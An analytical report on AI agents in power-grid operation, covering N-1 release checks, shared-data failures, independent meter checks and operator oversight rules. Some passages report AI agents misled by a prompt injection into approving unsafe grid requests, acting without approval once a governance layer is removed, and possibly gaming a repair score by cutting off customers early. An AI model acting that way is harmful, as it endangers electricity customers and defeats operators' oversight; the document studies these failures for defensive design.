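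NERC's *Transmission Operations*, the standard that binds North American transmission operators, requires a real-time assessment of present and post-contingency conditions at least once every 30 minutes. If the assessment finds a breach, the operator must start a plan to correct it. Stricter deadlines apply to interconnection reliability operating limits, whose breach could lead to instability, uncontrolled separation of the grid or a cascade. The operator may exceed each of these limits only for a set maximum time, which Anderson and colleagues put at 15 minutes in most cases, with disconnecting customers as the last resort. They also report that most companies run the assessment every five minutes, so that if a model fails, they have time to fix it before the 30 minutes are up.

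The European regulation requires a contingency analysis at least every 15 minutes. An operator that finds the grid insecure must restore N-1 security as soon as possible if it might not be able to react in time after losing a grid element, or if the problem could spread to other grids. Operators do not have to meet the N-1 criterion during switching sequences or while they prepare and carry out countermeasures. They also do not have to meet it where the consequences would stay local, unless their country decides otherwise.

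The exception for switching sequences makes sense for human operators, who may switch a few lines in a shift and leave the network in a stable configuration the rest of the time. An agent could rearrange the network every few minutes to save money or reduce losses, and the grid might then be in a switching sequence for much of the day. The regulation does not limit the total time spent in switching sequences, so a company that lets an agent switch lines would have to set its own limit.

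These duties remain when the software fails. NERC's *Real Time Assessments*, a guidance document written for an earlier version of the standard, gives examples of how to complete an assessment after a control centre has lost its contingency analysis or its whole energy management system. ReliabilityFirst's *Documenting Real time Assessment Internal Controls* (2020) describes the assessment as a person's judgement of the results of the state estimator and contingency analysis. But NERC defines the assessment only as an "evaluation of system conditions", so a company could argue that an agent's evaluation counts. ReliabilityFirst's reading is safer for now because it keeps staff in practice.

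### Two safe commands that are unsafe together

Suppose four identical parallel lines together carry 180 megawatts from a group of power stations to a city, and there is no other route. For simplicity, each line's normal and emergency ratings are both 100 megawatts.

| Lines in service | Flow on each line now | Flow on each line after one more loss | N-1 secure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45 MW | 60 MW | Yes |
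| 3 | 60 MW | 90 MW | Yes |
| 2 | 90 MW | 180 MW | No |

All three rows are within limits now. Only the last one fails the N-1 check, because a single remaining line would have to carry 180 megawatts.

Suppose two agents work on this grid. Agent A schedules maintenance and asks to open line 1. Agent B manages voltage and asks to open line 2, since lightly loaded lines push the voltage up and disconnecting one brings it down. Both requests arrive while all four lines are in service. The release check simulates A's command, finds 60 megawatts on each remaining line and 90 if another line is lost, and approves it. It then simulates B's command on the same state estimate, gets the same results, and approves that too.

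A few seconds later, two lines are open and the other two carry 90 megawatts each. No alarm sounds, because 90 is below the limit of 100. If lightning then strikes line 3, line 4 has to carry 180 megawatts, its protection disconnects it, and the city loses its whole supply. Neither agent made a mistake, and the release check correctly calculated the effects of both commands.

Adding up the effects of the two commands would not have revealed the problem either. Opening one line adds 15 megawatts to each of the others, so a program that added the two effects would predict 45 + 15 + 15 = 75 megawatts on each remaining line. The actual figure is 90, because the first opening changes the distribution factors for the second from 1/3 to 1/2. The program has to recalculate the factors for every new configuration.

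The same conflict can arise without any switching. If a line has room for another 30 megawatts after its worst contingency, two agents that each control a battery can both conclude that it is safe to feed in 20.

Two human operators could also make this mistake, but they are less likely to because they share a room, a log and a supervisor, and they switch slowly enough that the second usually sees the result of the first one's action on the screen. Anderson and colleagues also describe operators sending their proposed actions to the reliability coordinator for approval, so one reviewer sees the actions of different companies. Agents from different suppliers may have none of these safeguards unless someone builds them.

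Events in Germany on 4 November 2006 show what can happen when companies check separately. The grid operator E.ON Netz wanted to switch off a 380-kilovolt line from Diele to Conneforde that day. The *Interim Report* (2006) by UCTE, then the association of continental Europe's grid operators, found that E.ON and its neighbours RWE and TenneT had properly prepared the outage for the early hours of 5 November. E.ON then moved it to an earlier time, told the others very late and did not repeat the security check for the new time.

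According to a timeline from EPRG (2024), an energy policy group at Cambridge, E.ON's staff judged from experience at 9.30 in the evening, without an N-1 analysis, that the outage would be safe. RWE analysed its own area and found the loading high but secure. E.ON opened the line at 9.38, and warnings of high flows followed within minutes. A later analysis showed that the grid had not been N-1 secure. Shortly after ten, RWE phoned to ask for relief on a heavily loaded line between the two companies, and E.ON connected two busbars (the conductors that join lines within a substation), again without a simulation. E.ON expected the current to fall by 80 amperes, but it rose. Many lines then tripped, and the European grid broke into three parts with different frequencies, as the regulators' group ERGEG recorded.

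An agent subject to a mandatory release check could not have skipped the analysis as E.ON's staff did. This advantage of software might have prevented the disturbance. But RWE's analysis would still have given a secure result, because it covered only RWE's own area.

### Testing commands against a reserved state

The remedy for the four-line problem is to test commands one at a time, each against the grid as it will be after the already approved commands take effect. This requires a copy of the network model, called the reserved future state, in which every approved command is treated as done. The release check would work as follows.

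1. Take the latest state estimate and apply all approved commands that the equipment has not yet confirmed.
2. Apply the new command and calculate the flows and voltages.
3. Simulate every contingency on the list from there.
4. If all results are within limits, approve the command and add it to the reserved state. If not, refuse it or pass it to an operator.
5. Remove the reservation when measurements confirm that the breaker has moved, or when the approval expires.

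In the example, the check approves agent A's command and reserves the resulting grid state, which has three lines. It then tests agent B's command against that state and rejects it, because losing another line after that command would put 180 megawatts on the last one. Agent B can resubmit its command once line 1 is back in service, or lower the voltage another way, such as by switching a shunt device.

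The method has a flaw when a pending command makes the grid stronger. Suppose line 4 is already out for repair, agent C gets approval to close it, and agent B asks to open line 2. In the reserved state, all four lines are in service and B's command passes. If line 4 then fails to close, only two lines remain. The check should therefore test B's command both with and without the pending closure, or wait for confirmation. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten pending commands can leave the grid in 1,024 different configurations. It is simpler to allow only one unconfirmed command at a time in each part of the grid. This adds little delay in normal operation, because a breaker confirms its new position within seconds.

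The harder requirement is that everyone uses the same queue. A release check that covers two agents but not the operator at the next desk or the neighbouring company can still approve an unsafe combination. European law already requires operators to tell their neighbours in advance about switching that affects elements on the neighbours' contingency lists, and to assess the effects of a countermeasure together with the companies it affects. People can do that by phone for a few actions a day. For agents, the companies would need to exchange reserved states automatically and agree on whose command goes first. Relays cannot wait in a queue, so the check has to discard its reservations and start again whenever a relay trips a line.

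### Agents that run the check themselves

Researchers have built agents that carry out contingency studies, and the better designs leave the arithmetic to conventional software. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) show why in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*. They asked three recent models to calculate the flows on a standard test grid with 118 buses (junctions where lines, generators and loads meet). Without tools, the models were off by an average of 54 to 99 megawatts per line. When they could call pandapower, an open-source power-flow program, the error fell below 0.003 megawatts. Since pandapower did the calculation, the small error shows that the models called it correctly and reported its output accurately.

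Jin, Kim and Kwon (2025) applied the same principle to N-1 studies with GridMind, a prototype from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. A user asks a question in ordinary language, and a planning agent passes it to a specialist agent for scheduling or contingencies. That agent calls pandapower and explains the results. The paper presents GridMind as a co-pilot that gives operators recommendations, which is level 2.

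Jin and colleagues had six language models find the five most critical lines of the 118-bus grid. Five named the same lines and reported the same worst overload, 137%. The sixth, GPT-5 Mini, named one different line and reported 165%. The studies took 25 to 93 seconds. The researchers could check the agents' scheduling against a reference solution, but they had none for this ranking. The agreement therefore shows that the models are consistent but doesn't establish that they are right.

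A log of another session on the same grid shows how errors can arise outside the arithmetic. The agent simulated 186 contingencies and found 665 voltage violations but no overloaded lines. The highest loading it listed in its detailed checks was about 4.5% of the rating. This is hard to reconcile with the other session's overload of 137% unless the two runs used different ratings, and ratings that high would make the overload test meaningless. The agent also noticed that generation fell 374 megawatts short of demand in its starting case, and advised the user to resolve this before relying on small margins. That was good advice for an engineer at a desk, but a release check should have stopped when it found the shortfall.

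The experiment also suggests that an agent may rank contingencies to help a person read the results, but should not choose which ones the release check simulates. If GPT-5 Mini had chosen the five contingencies, the check would have skipped a line that the other models classed as critical.

Rojas and colleagues built GridDebugAgent, which goes further and tries to repair a grid. It checks the network's state, proposes an action such as changing a generator's voltage setpoint, applies it in pandapower, recalculates, and repeats until no violations remain or it runs out of steps. In one example, the loss of a line left the voltage too high at two buses. The agent lowered two generators' setpoints, and both voltages returned to the permitted range.

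The researchers tested it on 39 scenarios, 13 on each of three standard grids.

| Test grid | Fully repaired by GridDebugAgent | Fully repaired without tools | Violations before and after GridDebugAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 8 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 48 → 8 |
| 30 buses | 6 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 128 → 67 |
| 57 buses | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 321 → 162 |

The agent repaired 17 of the 39 cases and roughly halved the number of violations. In the comparison without tools, the model also had only one attempt, so part of the difference comes from the chance to try again. Performance fell on larger grids, and a real transmission grid has thousands of buses. However, the agent ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and current models would probably do much better.

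The study's definition of success would be a problem even with a better model. Rojas and colleagues counted a grid as repaired if the calculation found no violations after the agent's last action. They do not describe testing further contingencies from the repaired state. By this measure, the four-line grid with two lines open counts as healthy, since the two remaining lines carry 90 megawatts each. The measure also does not account for how the agent made the repair. The agent's tools included reducing customers' demand, which NERC accepts as a planned response to a contingency only after all other adjustments. An agent trained or selected on such a score could learn to cut off customers early, because that removes overloads quickly. Developers can avoid both problems by requiring a full N-1 run after each repair and subtracting points for every megawatt of lost supply.

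### What the check still guarantees

The result of the N-1 check does not depend on who or what proposed the command, or on how persuasive an agent's reasons are. If opening a line would leave another at 120% of its emergency rating after a further loss, the simulation shows the overload whether the command came from an operator, a conventional program or an agent. This holds only if the release check runs the simulation itself instead of accepting the agent's summary of one, and if the state estimate and network model are correct.

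N-1 security also gives some protection against commands that escape the check. If an agent opens the wrong line on a secure grid, the flows change much as they would if the line had failed, which the grid can withstand. However, the grid then lacks this protection until someone restores the margin, so a second wrong command may cause a blackout. The protection also covers only losses on the contingency list, which was never meant to include events such as an agent closing a breaker onto a line where a crew is working or changing the output of many small batteries at once.

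Speed is a bigger difficulty. The company must assess the grid at regular intervals, on the assumption that little changes between assessments except the weather, demand and the occasional fault. An agent that issues a command every 20 seconds issues 15 between assessments made five minutes apart, and 90 in the half-hour that NERC allows. The company would meet its duty even if the grid had been insecure for most of that half-hour.

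The obvious solution is to run the assessment after every command as well as every five minutes. If an agent had to wait for the five-minute cycle after each command, it could issue only 12 commands an hour, which is plenty for planned switching but too slow in an emergency. For 9,000 contingencies and 10,000 monitored lines, the linear test requires 90 million small sums, which an ordinary computer finishes in about a second. The release check could use this test to refuse clearly unsafe commands at once, then run the full calculation on those that pass.

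An agent's speed could also help the grid. Under both sets of rules, an operator may count on countermeasures that take effect before equipment overheats. Suppose each of the four lines can carry 200 megawatts for 15 minutes. With two lines open, a further loss puts 180 megawatts on the last one, which is acceptable if someone can reduce the flow to 100 megawatts within that time. An agent that could do this reliably would let the company carry more power over the same lines, which is one of the better economic arguments for level 4.

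If an agent's response counts towards N-1 security, the grid is secure only while the agent works. Europe already regulates a similar case, special protection schemes, which act automatically after particular disturbances. These schemes must be comparable in reliability to the main protection equipment, and the grid operator must evaluate in advance what happens if they malfunction. An agent whose response counts towards N-1 security should have to meet the same standard. The published results of agent pilots are far from sufficient to show that any agent meets it.

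## When the agent and the safety check use the same data

The N-1 check works only if the state estimate and the network model are correct, and an agent usually uses the same two inputs to propose a command. If either input is wrong, the same error can lead the agent to propose an unsafe command and the check to approve it, in which case their agreement gives the operator no extra assurance.

### Propose, simulate, release

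In most recent designs for control agents, the agent proposes a command, a release check simulates it, and only commands that pass are sent. In *Grid-Agent* (2025), one agent plans how to clear violations of the grid's limits, and another tests the plan in a sandbox, a simulation cut off from the real grid. *From Detection to Action* (2026) applies the same pattern to faults in industrial plants. Its agents propose corrective actions and simulate them, and mostly rule-based tests check whether the actions are safe. If the agents don't find a safe plan in time, the plant's safety system takes over.

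The program around the agent can enforce other rules too. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) connects a language model to a network model of the Greek transmission grid through a layer of conventional software. The layer runs only tools on a fixed list, stops the agent after a set number of steps, holds any action with side effects until an operator approves it, and takes every number in an answer from the simulation software. These four rules held in all 1,416 test runs with four language models, including runs with inputs meant to mislead the agent. The layer added 12 to 16 milliseconds per request.

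When the researchers removed the layer, the same model carried out all 45 runs that needed approval without getting it. This partly follows from the design, since the layer is what stops a run to ask for approval. The more informative result is that without the layer, the simulation software supported the figures in only 39% of the model's answers.

### The premise that software cannot guarantee

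The safety argument for a release check has four premises.

1. Every control command passes through the check.
2. The equipment carries out only commands that the check has released.
3. The simulation correctly predicts the state of the grid after the command.
4. The limits in the check cover everything that could make the command dangerous.

If all four premises hold, no released command is dangerous. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) proves a version of this from the first three, but only for the limits that engineers have written into the check.

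The first two premises concern access. Engineers can withhold the agent's credentials for the control server and then test whether the agent can reach it another way. The fourth depends on which limits engineers choose, and they can at least write down what they have left out, such as the position of field crews. The third premise is weak because it concerns the grid itself, and testing the software cannot show that a line's recorded rating is correct. Mylonas and colleagues make the same point in a footnote, explaining that their software is deterministic in the sense that identical inputs give identical outputs, which does not make the inputs certain.

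The third premise can fail because the measurements or the records are wrong, or because the grid changes between the simulation and the command. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, tested the last of these problems on agents that changed a database. In 36 trials, another program altered the database after the final check but before the agent's action. Every method that relied only on AI models to verify the action beforehand allowed the same 12 unsafe changes, and a conventional program that checked some of the conditions beforehand allowed 16. A full check inside the database transaction, where nothing could change between the check and the action, allowed none in 216 trials.

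A grid has no such lock, since nobody can stop demand from changing or lightning from striking while a breaker opens. Operators deal with sudden changes by keeping the grid N-1 secure, and a release check can help by simulating the command immediately before it goes out. But wrong measurements and records can last much longer than a few seconds, and repeating the simulation will not reveal them.

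### A perfect score on a perfect model

Rafy tested a release check in 1,000 trials on a standard test grid with 14 buses and 20 lines and transformers. Half the trials imitated an agent under attack. A random program, rather than a language model, proposed the commands, and Rafy set it to choose an unsafe command with a probability of 84% in the attack trials. It made 421 unsafe proposals in those 500 trials, such as opening a line whose loss would overload others. A program that tested only the format of each command let all 421 through, and a filter that looked for suspicious wording let 210 through. Rafy's check released none of them and took a median of 0.18 milliseconds per decision.

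The figure of 421 does not measure how often a real agent would make an unsafe proposal. The check and the scoring used the same grid model, measurements and limits, so a proposal counted as unsafe exactly when the check's own rule rejected it. Only a programming error could have produced a result other than zero. Rafy acknowledges this and presents the zero as proof that the program follows its rule, which is worth knowing about any safety software. The rule is weaker than the N-1 check because it does not simulate contingencies, and it does not cover voltage.

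Rafy's second experiment is the more useful one. The check kept its original data, but the scoring used a grid that differed from them.

| Size of the error | Unsafe commands approved, with wrong load measurements | Unsafe commands approved, with line ratings too high |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 16.9% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 30.1% |

Suppose the records give a line's rating as 100 megawatts when it is really 80. A command that would raise the flow to 90 passes the check and overloads the line by an eighth. The load errors did less damage because some were too high and others too low, so they partly cancelled out. The rating errors overstated the capacity of every line.

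### How often the records are wrong

Errors of 20% occur in real ratings. Certrec's *Florida Power & Light Co. Noncompliant with FAC-008-5 R6*, a consultancy's summary of a regional regulator's findings, describes a 2022 audit that inspected four substations and found wrong ratings at three. The company then inspected its whole network and found wrong ratings at 153 of 1,822 transmission facilities, or 8.4%. Judging by the size of the corrections, 49 facilities, or 2.7% of the total, had ratings more than 20% too high. Rafy's test, in which every line's rating is wrong at once, is therefore much harsher than the conditions on this company's network, but one wrong rating is enough to cause a problem if an agent relies on that line.

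All 153 of Florida's corrections lowered the rating, probably because a line can carry only as much as its weakest component, and overlooking that component makes the recorded rating too high. Certrec's *Mississippi Power Company (MPC) Noncompliant With FAC-009-1 R1* describes a substation whose drawings showed double jumpers, the short conductors that connect a line to its switch, rated at 2,808 amperes. The installed jumper was a single one rated at 1,496 amperes, slightly less than the line itself. The line's rating was therefore less than 1% too high, but the company found 15 other ratings that were 7% to 44% too high.

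Such errors are less common elsewhere. In the wider review by Mississippi Power and its affiliates, fewer than 0.4% of the components they examined led to a change in a facility's rating. Wrong ratings also seldom do harm under human operation, since most lines run well below their limits. Florida Power & Light found only one line that had carried more than its correct rating. If a company tells an agent to carry as much power as possible, the agent could use up this margin. It will load the lines that appear to have the most spare capacity, and an inflated rating makes a line's spare capacity look larger than it is.

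NERC's *ERO Enterprise Themes and Best Practices for Sustaining Accurate Facility Ratings* (2022) lists mundane causes of rating errors: crews who replace equipment after a storm without updating the records, and companies that merge databases without inspecting the equipment or rely too heavily on drawings and manufacturers' figures. Such errors can go undetected for a long time. In a 2021 case, enforcement staff at FERC, the US federal energy regulator, found wrong clearance measurements on most of the western utility PacifiCorp's transmission lines. The company used these measurements, which include the height of a line above the ground, to calculate its ratings.

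Records of distribution networks are often worse. In *From Imperfect Signals to Trustworthy Structure*, Li, Mai and colleagues (2025) worked with Oncor, a large Texas utility, and reported that its base records of connections and phases were around 80% accurate. Inspectors had found meters assigned to transformers miles away or across a river. A phase is one of the three conductors that most power lines use, and a house or small solar unit often connects to only one of them. *Unbalanced Multi-Phase Distribution Grid Topology Estimation and Bus Phase Identification* (2018) mentions grids in which up to 10% of the phase labels are wrong or missing. Equipment settings can also be hard to obtain. According to NERC's *Inverter Based Resource Modeling Deficiencies Aggregated Report*, many owners of solar, wind and battery plants did not have the requested data readily available, and several large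 owners struggled to obtain even basic controller settings.

### Diversity against common-cause failure

Safety engineers have a name for the failure of several supposedly separate safeguards for one shared reason: common-cause failure. A small calculation shows how much it matters. Let a be the chance that an agent's proposal is unsafe, m the chance that the check misses an unsafe proposal through a fault of its own, and c the chance that an error in the shared data misleads both. Then

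chance of an unsafe release = c + (1 − c) × a × m

If the agent's error rate (a) is 2%, the check's miss rate (m) is 5% and the rate of shared errors (c) is zero, one command in 1,000 is an unsafe release. If c is 1%, the figure rises to about 11 in 1,000, and halving the agent's error rate would lower it only to about 10.5. When shared errors cause most unsafe releases, improving the agent hardly helps, and neither does adding a second simulation that uses the same data.

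The usual remedy is diversity, which means building safeguards that don't depend on the same parts, methods or information. IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, includes requirements of this kind. But diversity is hard to achieve. In 1986, the computer scientists Knight and Leveson showed that program versions from separate developers failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent (cited in Xia, *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, 2026). *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) extends this finding to AI agents that write software. If an agent misunderstands a task and also writes the tests, the tests will confirm the misunderstanding. A second agent helps only if it does not inherit the first one's interpretation, and two agents that run on the same model may still share some errors.

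A company could therefore use a different AI model for the check or give it a different data source. Zheng and colleagues tested these options, separately and together, in simulated data-centre tasks such as restarting jobs or changing access rights. An action went ahead only if a second model call, acting as the check, agreed with the first. The researchers counted how often both calls approved an unsafe action.

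| | Same data source | Independent data source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different model | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing the data source helped almost four times as much as changing the model. The advantage was greatest when the shared source was out of date. In that case, two different models approved 82% of unsafe actions when both used the shared source, and 7% when one of them used the independent source. The advantage shrank when all the sources were out of date. The exact figures depend on how often the researchers made each source fail, and the models were small enough to run on a laptop. In a side test on financial questions, the independent source brought no benefit, apparently because the models could not judge the answers. A power-flow program does not have that problem, so the data source probably matters even more on a grid than it did in these tests.

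For ratings, NERC similarly recommends that qualified people inspect the equipment in the field, and that they be independent of whoever maintains the ratings. An operator who approves an agent's command from the usual screen does not provide this kind of independent check, because the screen shows the same state estimate the agent used.

### A check with its own meters

Xia built a release check on this principle for a common problem in distribution grids. Around midday, solar panels push up the voltage on their line, so the operator caps how much power they may export. A request to raise the caps is safe if no voltage ends up above 105% of its nominal value.

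The experiment avoids the circularity of Rafy's first test. A simulation of a standard 123-bus feeder with 26 solar systems stands in for the real grid. The operator has a separate network model, built from records that may be wrong. Both the ordinary check and the independent one use only information available to the operator, while a hidden evaluator scores their decisions on the simulated grid. Xia generated 1,654 requests, each of which would bring the highest voltage to just above or just below the limit.

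The ordinary check estimates the present voltages, applies the usual statistical tests for bad data, and simulates the request. With correct data, it worked well, approving 3% of the unsafe requests and refusing 3% of the safe ones.

The independent check adds readings from four customers' electricity meters, which the utility collects over a separate channel. It does not ask whether the readings agree with the state estimate. Instead, it tests the safety of the request again, starting from each meter:

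meter reading + predicted rise ≤ voltage limit

Suppose the nominal voltage is 240 volts, so the limit is 252. The state estimate puts the voltage at a house at 246 volts, and the model predicts that the request will raise it by 4. The ordinary check calculates 250 volts and approves the request. But the meter at the house reads 250 volts. The independent check uses that reading instead of the state estimate, calculates 254 volts, and refuses the request.

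This test, which Xia calls anchored, does not use the estimated voltage, but it still depends on the predicted rise, which may be wrong if the records are wrong. The check therefore also applies a quarter or half of the request as a trial and compares the change at the meters with the prediction. If half the request should add 2 volts and the meter shows a rise of 3.5, the model is wrong somewhere and the request goes to an operator.

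| What is wrong | Unsafe requests approved by the ordinary check | Unsafe requests approved by the independent check |
|---|---|---|
| False telemetry from the solar systems | 95% | 3.1% |
| A solar unit on a different phase from the one in the records | 42% | 12% |
| A line with 60% more impedance than the records show | 24% | 10% |
| A voltage regulator one step off its reported position | 14% | 1% |
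| A solar unit with its automatic voltage control switched off | 12% | 3% |

The false telemetry did so much damage because the tests for bad data barely responded to it. A distribution feeder has few other measurements to compare it with. The tests did catch large errors in the records, such as a switch listed in the wrong position, but the ordinary check then rejected every safe request until someone corrected the record.

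Wrong phases remained the hardest of these errors because the record that assigns a meter to a phase comes from the same database as the network model. One wrong label can therefore corrupt both the prediction and the interpretation of the reading. Whether a meter provides an independent check depends on the fault. For the transmission ratings discussed above, a meter can show that the flow on a line is higher than the estimate, but not how much current the line can carry. To determine that, someone has to inspect the line or measure its temperature or sag.

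Xia also tried simpler remedies. A safety margin of 1% let 22% of the unsafe requests through under false telemetry, and refused every safe one. Asking the solar systems for their readings a second time barely helped, because the answers came over the same compromised channel. Adding the four meter readings to the state estimator worked better, but it still approved 32% of unsafe requests, compared with 8% for the anchored test when both were set to refuse safe requests equally often. The estimator averages the meter readings with the false data, whereas a single meter reading can block a request in the anchored test. Giving the suspect telemetry much less weight in the estimator closed most of the gap, but a company would have to know beforehand which data to distrust.

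### What the independent check costs

The independent check refused 22% of the safe requests when nothing was wrong, against 3% for the ordinary check. Meter error explains most of this difference. In the example above, a request that would bring the voltage to a harmless 251.5 volts fails if the meter reads 0.7 volts too high, a typical error of 0.3%. With more meters, the check catches more unsafe requests, but each meter adds another chance of such an error. Going from one meter to 16 cut the share of unsafe requests approved under false telemetry from 19% to 0.2%, but raised the share of safe requests refused from 11% to 37%.

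For ordinary operation, 22% is too high an estimate, because Xia placed every safe request within 1% of the voltage limit to make the test difficult. The anchored test refused 56% of the safe requests within 0.25% of the limit, but only 1% of those between 0.75% and 1% away. A utility could reserve the extra meters for requests whose predicted result is close to the limit. Reading them takes minutes, which is fast enough for a change to solar export caps but too slow for an emergency.

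The protection is also weaker against an attacker who has studied the check. At first, attacks designed for the check got 87% of unsafe requests through, because the predicted rise still depended partly on telemetry. Xia fixed this by calculating the rise from the operator's own setpoints. Tailored attacks then got 20% through, compared with 78% against the estimator with added meter readings. These figures come from one simulated feeder and a limited set of attacks, so a utility should not expect the same percentages. The ranking of the methods seems more dependable, though the estimator did better in a few cases, such as when only a small part of the telemetry was false.

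### Claude models in the agent's role

Until then, every request had gone through every check, regardless of who made it. In November 2026, Xia put three of Anthropic's Claude models in the agent's role: Haiku 5.5 (the smallest), Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 (the largest). Before deciding whether to approve, reduce, refuse or escalate a request, they could run the state estimator, simulate the request, read customers' meters and make a trial step. Xia expected them to fail as the ordinary check had, because their tools gave them the same state estimate.

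Without being told to verify the estimate, the models read the independent meters in 89% to 100% of the runs. Under false telemetry, they faced 174 unsafe requests and caused no violations, while a simple script that relied on the estimate carried out every request. This is better than earlier evidence would suggest. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents flagged 91% of explicit tool errors but only 59% of wrong values that looked plausible. Errors were probably easier for Xia's agents to find because they had a second source to compare with the first and the tools labelled where each value came from.

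When the data were correct, their caution meant they released only 68% to 76% of the solar power that was safe to release. The simple script combined with the independent check released 96%.

The models' safe behavior was also fragile. Xia repeated the test with a prompt injection, which is text in the input data that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. Haiku then approved two unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters in the wrong places, and Opus was unaffected. Wrong phase records led to five violations in 69 unsafe requests across the three models.

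### Rules in a prompt and rules outside the agent

A company can respond to such lapses by writing the procedure into the agent's prompt or enforcing it with a program outside the agent. Xia tested both. With the procedure in the prompt, no model fully approved an unsafe request under false telemetry, even with the injected text. But with wrong phase records, violations rose from five to seven. The numbers are too small to show that the prompt made things worse, but there is no sign that it helped. A script that followed the written procedure exactly did no better than the models, causing six violations in 23 requests. Part of the problem was the wording, because rules short enough for a prompt used rough thresholds, and the models applied these instead of their own judgement.

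Xia then applied the independent check to the decisions the models had made without the procedure. Across 330 unsafe requests, the check reduced the number of violations from eight to one. The gain is small because the models had already avoided most violations, and much of it comes from cases where the injected text had misled them.

A further experiment gave Haiku and Sonnet the independent check as a tool, to separate the quality of the check from the obligation to use it. Its use was optional in one version, while in the other the simulated grid accepted only commands that the check had approved.

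| Who made the requests | Runs in which it used the check voluntarily | Violations, voluntary use | Violations, compulsory use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 93% | 10 of 164 | 12 of 164 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 11 of 164 | 14 of 164 |
| Script that never used the check | 0% | 72 of 164 | 0 of 164 |

Making the safety check compulsory did not reduce the models' violations, and the small increases could be due to chance. The requirement did not help because nearly all the violations, whether the check was voluntary or compulsory, came from requests that the check had wrongly approved, mostly because of a wrong phase record.

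Enforcement is still necessary. The script in the last row caused 72 violations when it could skip the check. Enforcing the check prevented all of them, although the script then released no power at all. A utility cannot be sure that its agent will always behave like Sonnet rather than like the script, because the utility may switch to a cheaper model or the supplier may update the present one. Voluntary correction can also be weak in small models. When Zheng and colleagues showed agents independent evidence against an unsafe action and let them reconsider, 70% of the actions were still unsafe. With an enforced check, a company doesn't need to measure the agent's diligence again after every change of model. In Xia's experiment, enforcement reduced safe solar power by 2 to 5 percentage points, which seems a small loss.

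Prompts are still useful for advising the agent when to read a meter or call an operator, because a lapse does little harm if a sound check follows. A program outside the agent should enforce any rule that must hold for every command, and that program should gather its own evidence and select which meters to read. A utility would have to correct its phase records or make larger trial steps to reduce the violations that remained in Xia's last experiment, but larger steps could themselves push the voltage over the limit.

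## Operator authorization of an agent's commands

A release check can use only the data and limits engineers gave it. An operator may also know that a crew is running late, or that a breaker stuck last week. Many designs therefore require a qualified person to approve an agent's command before it is sent.

An operator who approves a command is supposed to have the legal authority to change the grid, be competent to judge the change, know the present situation and be able to answer for the result afterwards. In a control room, these conditions are usually met together because one trained person sits at the desk for the whole shift and works out most of the actions personally. When software prepares the command, the operator may meet some conditions but not others. For example, an operator with a valid certificate and full authority may approve the command without having looked at the grid,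 and the log entry will be the same as after a careful study.

### Certificates and authority in North America

NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* requires each transmission operator to staff its real-time operating positions with people who hold a valid NERC certificate. The certificate covers transmission operations, emergencies, system operations, protection and control, and voltage and reactive power. Reliability coordinators need a certificate that covers eight areas. NERC classes any failure to staff a position with a certified person as a severe violation. Staff keep their certificates by completing approved courses, and NERC's *Operations Personnel Training* requires their employers to run a systematic training programme.

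The authority to act comes from the transmission operations standard, TOP-001-6, which requires a transmission operator to keep its area reliable through its own actions or by issuing operating instructions to others. Power stations and distribution companies must obey these instructions unless they physically cannot or doing so would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. TOP-001-6 and the credentials standard, PER-003-2, are the current versions of the two main standards. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026* (2026) lists five new or revised standards that take effect on 1 October 2026, but neither PER-003 nor TOP-001 is among them.

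Neither standard requires a person to approve each command. The credentials standard governs who staffs the control desk, and a company proves compliance by producing lists of positions, certificates and work schedules. Automatic generation control can therefore adjust power stations every few seconds without breaching it. Read literally, the standard would also let a company run an agent at level 4 all night, as long as a certified operator was on shift. Any requirement to approve each command would then be company policy, which the company could relax without breaching either standard.

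The rules prevent an agent from taking the operator's place. NERC's glossary defines a system operator as an individual at a control centre who operates the grid, or directs its operation, in real time. FERC's *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard* (2014) approved the latest changes to that definition. The glossary also describes an operating instruction as a command by operating personnel. If an agent sent a message to a power station on its own, the station would probably not have to obey until an operator confirmed it.

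A trainee is the closest thing in the rules to a supervised agent. Under the credentials standard, someone without a certificate may do an operator's work only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same position, who keeps ultimate responsibility. This is a good model for responsibility, since the supervisor cannot blame the trainee, but it works less well for supervision. A supervisor can keep up with a trainee's work and learns over several weeks which mistakes to expect. An agent can prepare dozens of commands in the time a trainee needs for one, and its mistakes may change after a software update.

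NERC's operations standard may help control updates to an agent. It requires companies to give their operators the authority to approve planned outages and maintenance of control equipment and of monitoring and assessment tools. If a company counts the agent among those tools, the agent's supplier should not be able to replace the underlying model mid-shift without an operator's consent.

NERC's certification rule covers reliability coordinators, transmission operators and the balancing authorities that match generation to demand, but not a town's distribution controller or a refinery operator. Some of the most likely early tasks for agents, such as adjusting the export caps of solar systems, are in distribution grids, where authorization depends mostly on company procedures and local safety law.

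### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Annex III of the EU AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as safety components in the management and operation of electricity, water, gas or heating supply. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or override their output, and stop them. The design must also enable those people to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Companies that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

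The Act requires that a person be able to intervene, but not that a person approve every command. It goes further for remote biometric identification, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A grid company could let an agent act within limits and still comply if a trained operator watches it and has a stop button, with enough time and information to use it.

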